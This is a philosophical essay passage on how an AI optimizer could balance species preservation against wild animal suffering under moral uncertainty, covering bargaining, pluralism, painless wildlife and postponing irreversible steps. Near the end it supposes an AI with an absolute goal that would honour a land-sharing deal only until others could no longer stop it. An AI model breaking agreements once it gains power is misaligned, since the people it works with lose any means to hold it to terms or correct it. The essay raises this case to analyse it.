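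Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) discuss a similar case in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. Heiyau is almost sure that insects feel nothing, but there are so many of them that she devotes nearly all her time and money to helping them. Many people would call this fanatical, though Greaves and Cotton-Barratt aren't certain it is a mistake.

They examine whether the competing views could bargain instead. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), traces this to a suggestion by Nick Bostrom and others that moral theories could act like delegates in a parliament. If *p* is the probability that ecocentrism is right, the bargain maximises

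(*E*(*x*) − *E*₀)^*p* × (1 − *x* − *S*₀)^(1 − *p*)

Multiplying all of one view's scores by a million doesn't change which division of the land the bargain selects. So if both views are equally likely and would score zero without a deal, the bargain still leaves 20% of the land wild, however many springtails there are. If the ecocentrist values every hectare equally, the wild share is *p*.

Other writers reach a similar division more directly. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores giving each moral theory a share of a person's resources in proportion to her confidence in it, then treating the theories as parties that can bargain with their shares. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers someone torn between two charities, who might give 60% of her donations to one and 40% to the other.

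One problem that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise for bargaining arises when both sides value every hectare equally. Leaving half the world wild then comes out as exactly as good as tossing a coin to decide whether to leave all of it wild or none, though hardly anyone who wants a compromise would be content with the coin toss.

The other problem is that the result depends on how many decisions people make at once. Suppose an island full of rare species is worth 9 to the ecocentrist and 1 to the sentientist, while a plain is worth 1 and 9. If the two sides bargain over each place separately, they split both in half and each gets a total of 5. If they bargain over both together, the ecocentrist takes the island, the sentientist takes the plain, and each gets 9. Bargaining over many decisions together seems excellent advice for negotiators, but this dependence is awkward for a theory of what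 a person ought to do, because she could always have included another decision.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer expected choiceworthiness, at least in a version that makes the theories comparable by adjusting for how widely their scores vary. This adjustment also stops one theory from winning simply because its numbers are huge. Some protection of this kind seems essential for an agent able to remake the Earth, since a small mistake about the moral weight of mites could otherwise lead it to destroy nearly every forest.

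### Caring about both

Someone who is sure of their values can also want a compromise if they are a pluralist, meaning that they think several things matter for their own sake. Monists think only one thing does. Sandler and other environmental ethicists defend pluralism. Sandler and Palmer explain that, on pluralist views, ecosystems have cultural, historical, scientific and other kinds of value, which cannot all be reduced to animal welfare. They describe the movement against wild animal suffering as monist because it treats the welfare of individuals, human and animal, as all that matters.

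Arne Naess, the Norwegian philosopher who founded deep ecology, gave an example of how a pluralist might think about a parasite. He considered a fly whose larvae live in the nostrils of reindeer and can, in rare cases, suffocate them. Katz reports that Naess agreed there is a presumption against eliminating the parasite but concluded that "the very prolonged, cruel sufferings of the reindeer count more".

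A monist, who values only one of the two goals, compromises either to accommodate people she thinks are mistaken or to hedge against being mistaken herself. She has a reason to abandon the compromise once she gains enough power or confidence. A pluralist values both goals, so she would keep the compromise even if she could impose anything she liked. Pluralism is therefore a much more stable basis for an agreement.

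A monist will ask a pluralist how much suffering one species is worth. People often make reasonable choices between things they can't measure on a common scale, and Naess could answer for one fly without having a general rule. But an AI that optimizes has to rank every outcome, so if the pluralist gives it no weights, it will choose them itself. If she gives it fixed weights and values every hectare equally, it will still choose one extreme. To get a compromise, she has to tell it that a loss matters more when little is left, which she probably already believes.

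### Wildlife without pain

The most ambitious compromise would keep wolves hunting deer but remove the pain. Forethought uses the term "hybrid good" for a single use of resources that two views can both value highly. A wild ecosystem in which nothing suffers would be a clear example.

David Pearce's website, HedWeb, summarizes the idea as "Nociception is vital, pain is optional". Animals would still detect and respond to injuries, but the injuries would hurt much less or not at all. HedWeb's *Towards a Post-Darwinian Biosphere* suggests that gene drives could reduce suffering in any sexually reproducing species for about $10,000 each, and make the whole non-human biosphere happy for several hundred million dollars. At $10,000 per species, that total would cover tens of thousands of species, which is enough for most vertebrates but not for the million or so named insect species. The per-species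 estimate also seems far too low, because scientists have spent years developing a gene drive for one mosquito species and have not yet released it.

It may be impossible to remove pain without changing how animals behave. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that follows brain damage, can recognise pain but don't mind it, and some fail to protect themselves from injury. A deer with the condition might not run from a wolf until it was too late. Reducing Suffering's *Will gene drives reduce wild animal suffering* argues that reducing pain sensitivity across all animals would dramatically change ecosystems. Reduced sensitivity would also have to be constantly reintroduced, like other traits that make animals less likely to survive and reproduce.

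Animals also suffer from hunger and fear, not just pain, and these feelings affect where they feed and when they hide. Engineers would have to replace each feeling with something that has the same effect on behaviour but doesn't feel bad. Nobody knows whether that is possible, though a very powerful AI might find out.

If people succeeded in redesigning the inner life of every animal in a forest to reduce suffering, an ecocentrist who values species and natural processes would lose very little. The wolves would still hunt, and the weaker deer would still die young. She would object only if she also wanted nature to be free from human control.

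A sentientist who cares only about suffering would have no further complaint about the forest, but one who also values happiness would, since an early death still deprives a fawn of good years and other uses of the land might produce more happiness. In the model, if she values painless wild land half as much as managed land, weighting the two goals equally leaves 40% of the land wild instead of 16%. If she values it three quarters as much, all of the land stays wild. Even partial success would therefore make the two goals much easier to combine, and an optimizer would have less reason to sacrifice either.

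### Postponing what nobody can undo

If people can't agree now, they could avoid steps that would settle the question for good, such as wiping out predators, seeding other planets with life, or permanently committing an AI to a view on either. Meanwhile, they could vaccinate wild animals, test contraceptives on them and do research. Almost everyone in the dispute has some reason to accept this compromise, because their own view might turn out to be wrong.

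Waiting while research continues mostly sets back the sentientist's goal. The ecocentrist keeps her forests, but every year of delay means another year of starvation and disease for wild animals, and nobody can compensate those that die in the meantime. Katz doesn't think research alone is an adequate response, and draws a comparison to the COVID pandemic, when most people accepted lockdowns even though these were unprecedented and certain to hurt some of them.

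One reply is that delay does harm only if acting sooner would have helped. If Delon and Purves are right that nobody can yet expect large interventions to reduce suffering, a sentientist loses very little by waiting. This reply doesn't apply to treatments that already work, but a rule against irreversible steps would allow most of those.

Another reply is that a short delay can protect a very long future. If an intervention's benefits would last 1,000 years, waiting a century gives up a tenth of them, so the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of ruining everything by about ten percentage points. If the benefits would last a million years, lowering that chance by a hundredth of a percentage point is enough. This argument is strong for anyone who adds up welfare over time, but weaker for someone who thinks each animal has its own claim to help, because the animals that go without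 help during the delay are not the ones that benefit from it.

Waiting can hurt the ecocentrist as well. Mice may wipe out a species of albatross while people debate whether to poison the mice. Katz thinks conservationists should be cautious too, and advises against returning predators to ecosystems that have adjusted to their absence. Still, a ban on irreversible steps tends to favour the ecocentrist, since extinction is the clearest example. An animal's death is just as final, but few people would count it as an irreversible step, because another animal usually takes its place.

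Postponement also assumes that people, or the AI advising them, will eventually know better. Anima International points out that this depends on whether sufficiently intelligent agents would all reach the same moral truth. If they would, people could do enormous harm by fixing their present opinions in an AI. Otherwise, there is no reason to trust a future AI's values more than our own, and an AI that waits for an answer could wait forever while the status quo continues.

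A fairer version would set a date for reviewing the decision and require the ecocentrist to concede something in return for the delay. She could accept reversible help for animals now, including in places she would rather leave alone, and support research into painless ways of limiting their numbers. Designers would also have to define "irreversible" carefully, because an optimizer could change a forest irreversibly through a thousand small steps that are each reversible on their own.

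### An absolute priority on ending suffering

All six compromises assume that a sentientist will accept some suffering in exchange for something else, but some people won't. Suppose an AI gives ending suffering absolute priority, so that no amount of anything else can make up for even a little of it. In a weighted sum, this amounts to giving suffering an infinite weight, and the AI leaves no wild land where animals can suffer, whatever the shape of the curve for species.

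An agent that sought only to minimize wild animal suffering would treat policies that serve both goals as first steps. It could accept a duty to preserve species as a limit on its actions only if it could keep them without any risk of suffering, perhaps as frozen embryos. It might agree to divide the land while others were strong enough to stop it from taking all of it, but it would have a reason to break the deal as soon as they weren't. It would postpone an irreversible step only if waiting led to less suffering in the end.

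Nash's method can't represent such an agent with ordinary numbers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that every moral theory ranks gambles by expected value, so a large enough chance of a great benefit can outweigh a small chance of harm, but for this agent it never does.

An AI with an absolute duty to end wild animal suffering might reject even a compromise that kept wild animals but removed their capacity for pain. If that capacity had a one-in-a-billion chance of evolving again, and an empty planet had a slightly smaller chance, the AI would prefer the empty planet for that reason alone. An AI with an absolute duty to preserve wild nature would likewise reject a harmless vaccine if it interfered with natural selection at all.

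Few people hold either view in this absolute form. But under expected choiceworthiness, a person who gives the absolute view even a 1% chance of being right has to follow it, because 1% of an infinite weight is still infinite. To avoid this, she needs to limit how much any one theory can count before she gives an optimizer her probabilities for each theory.
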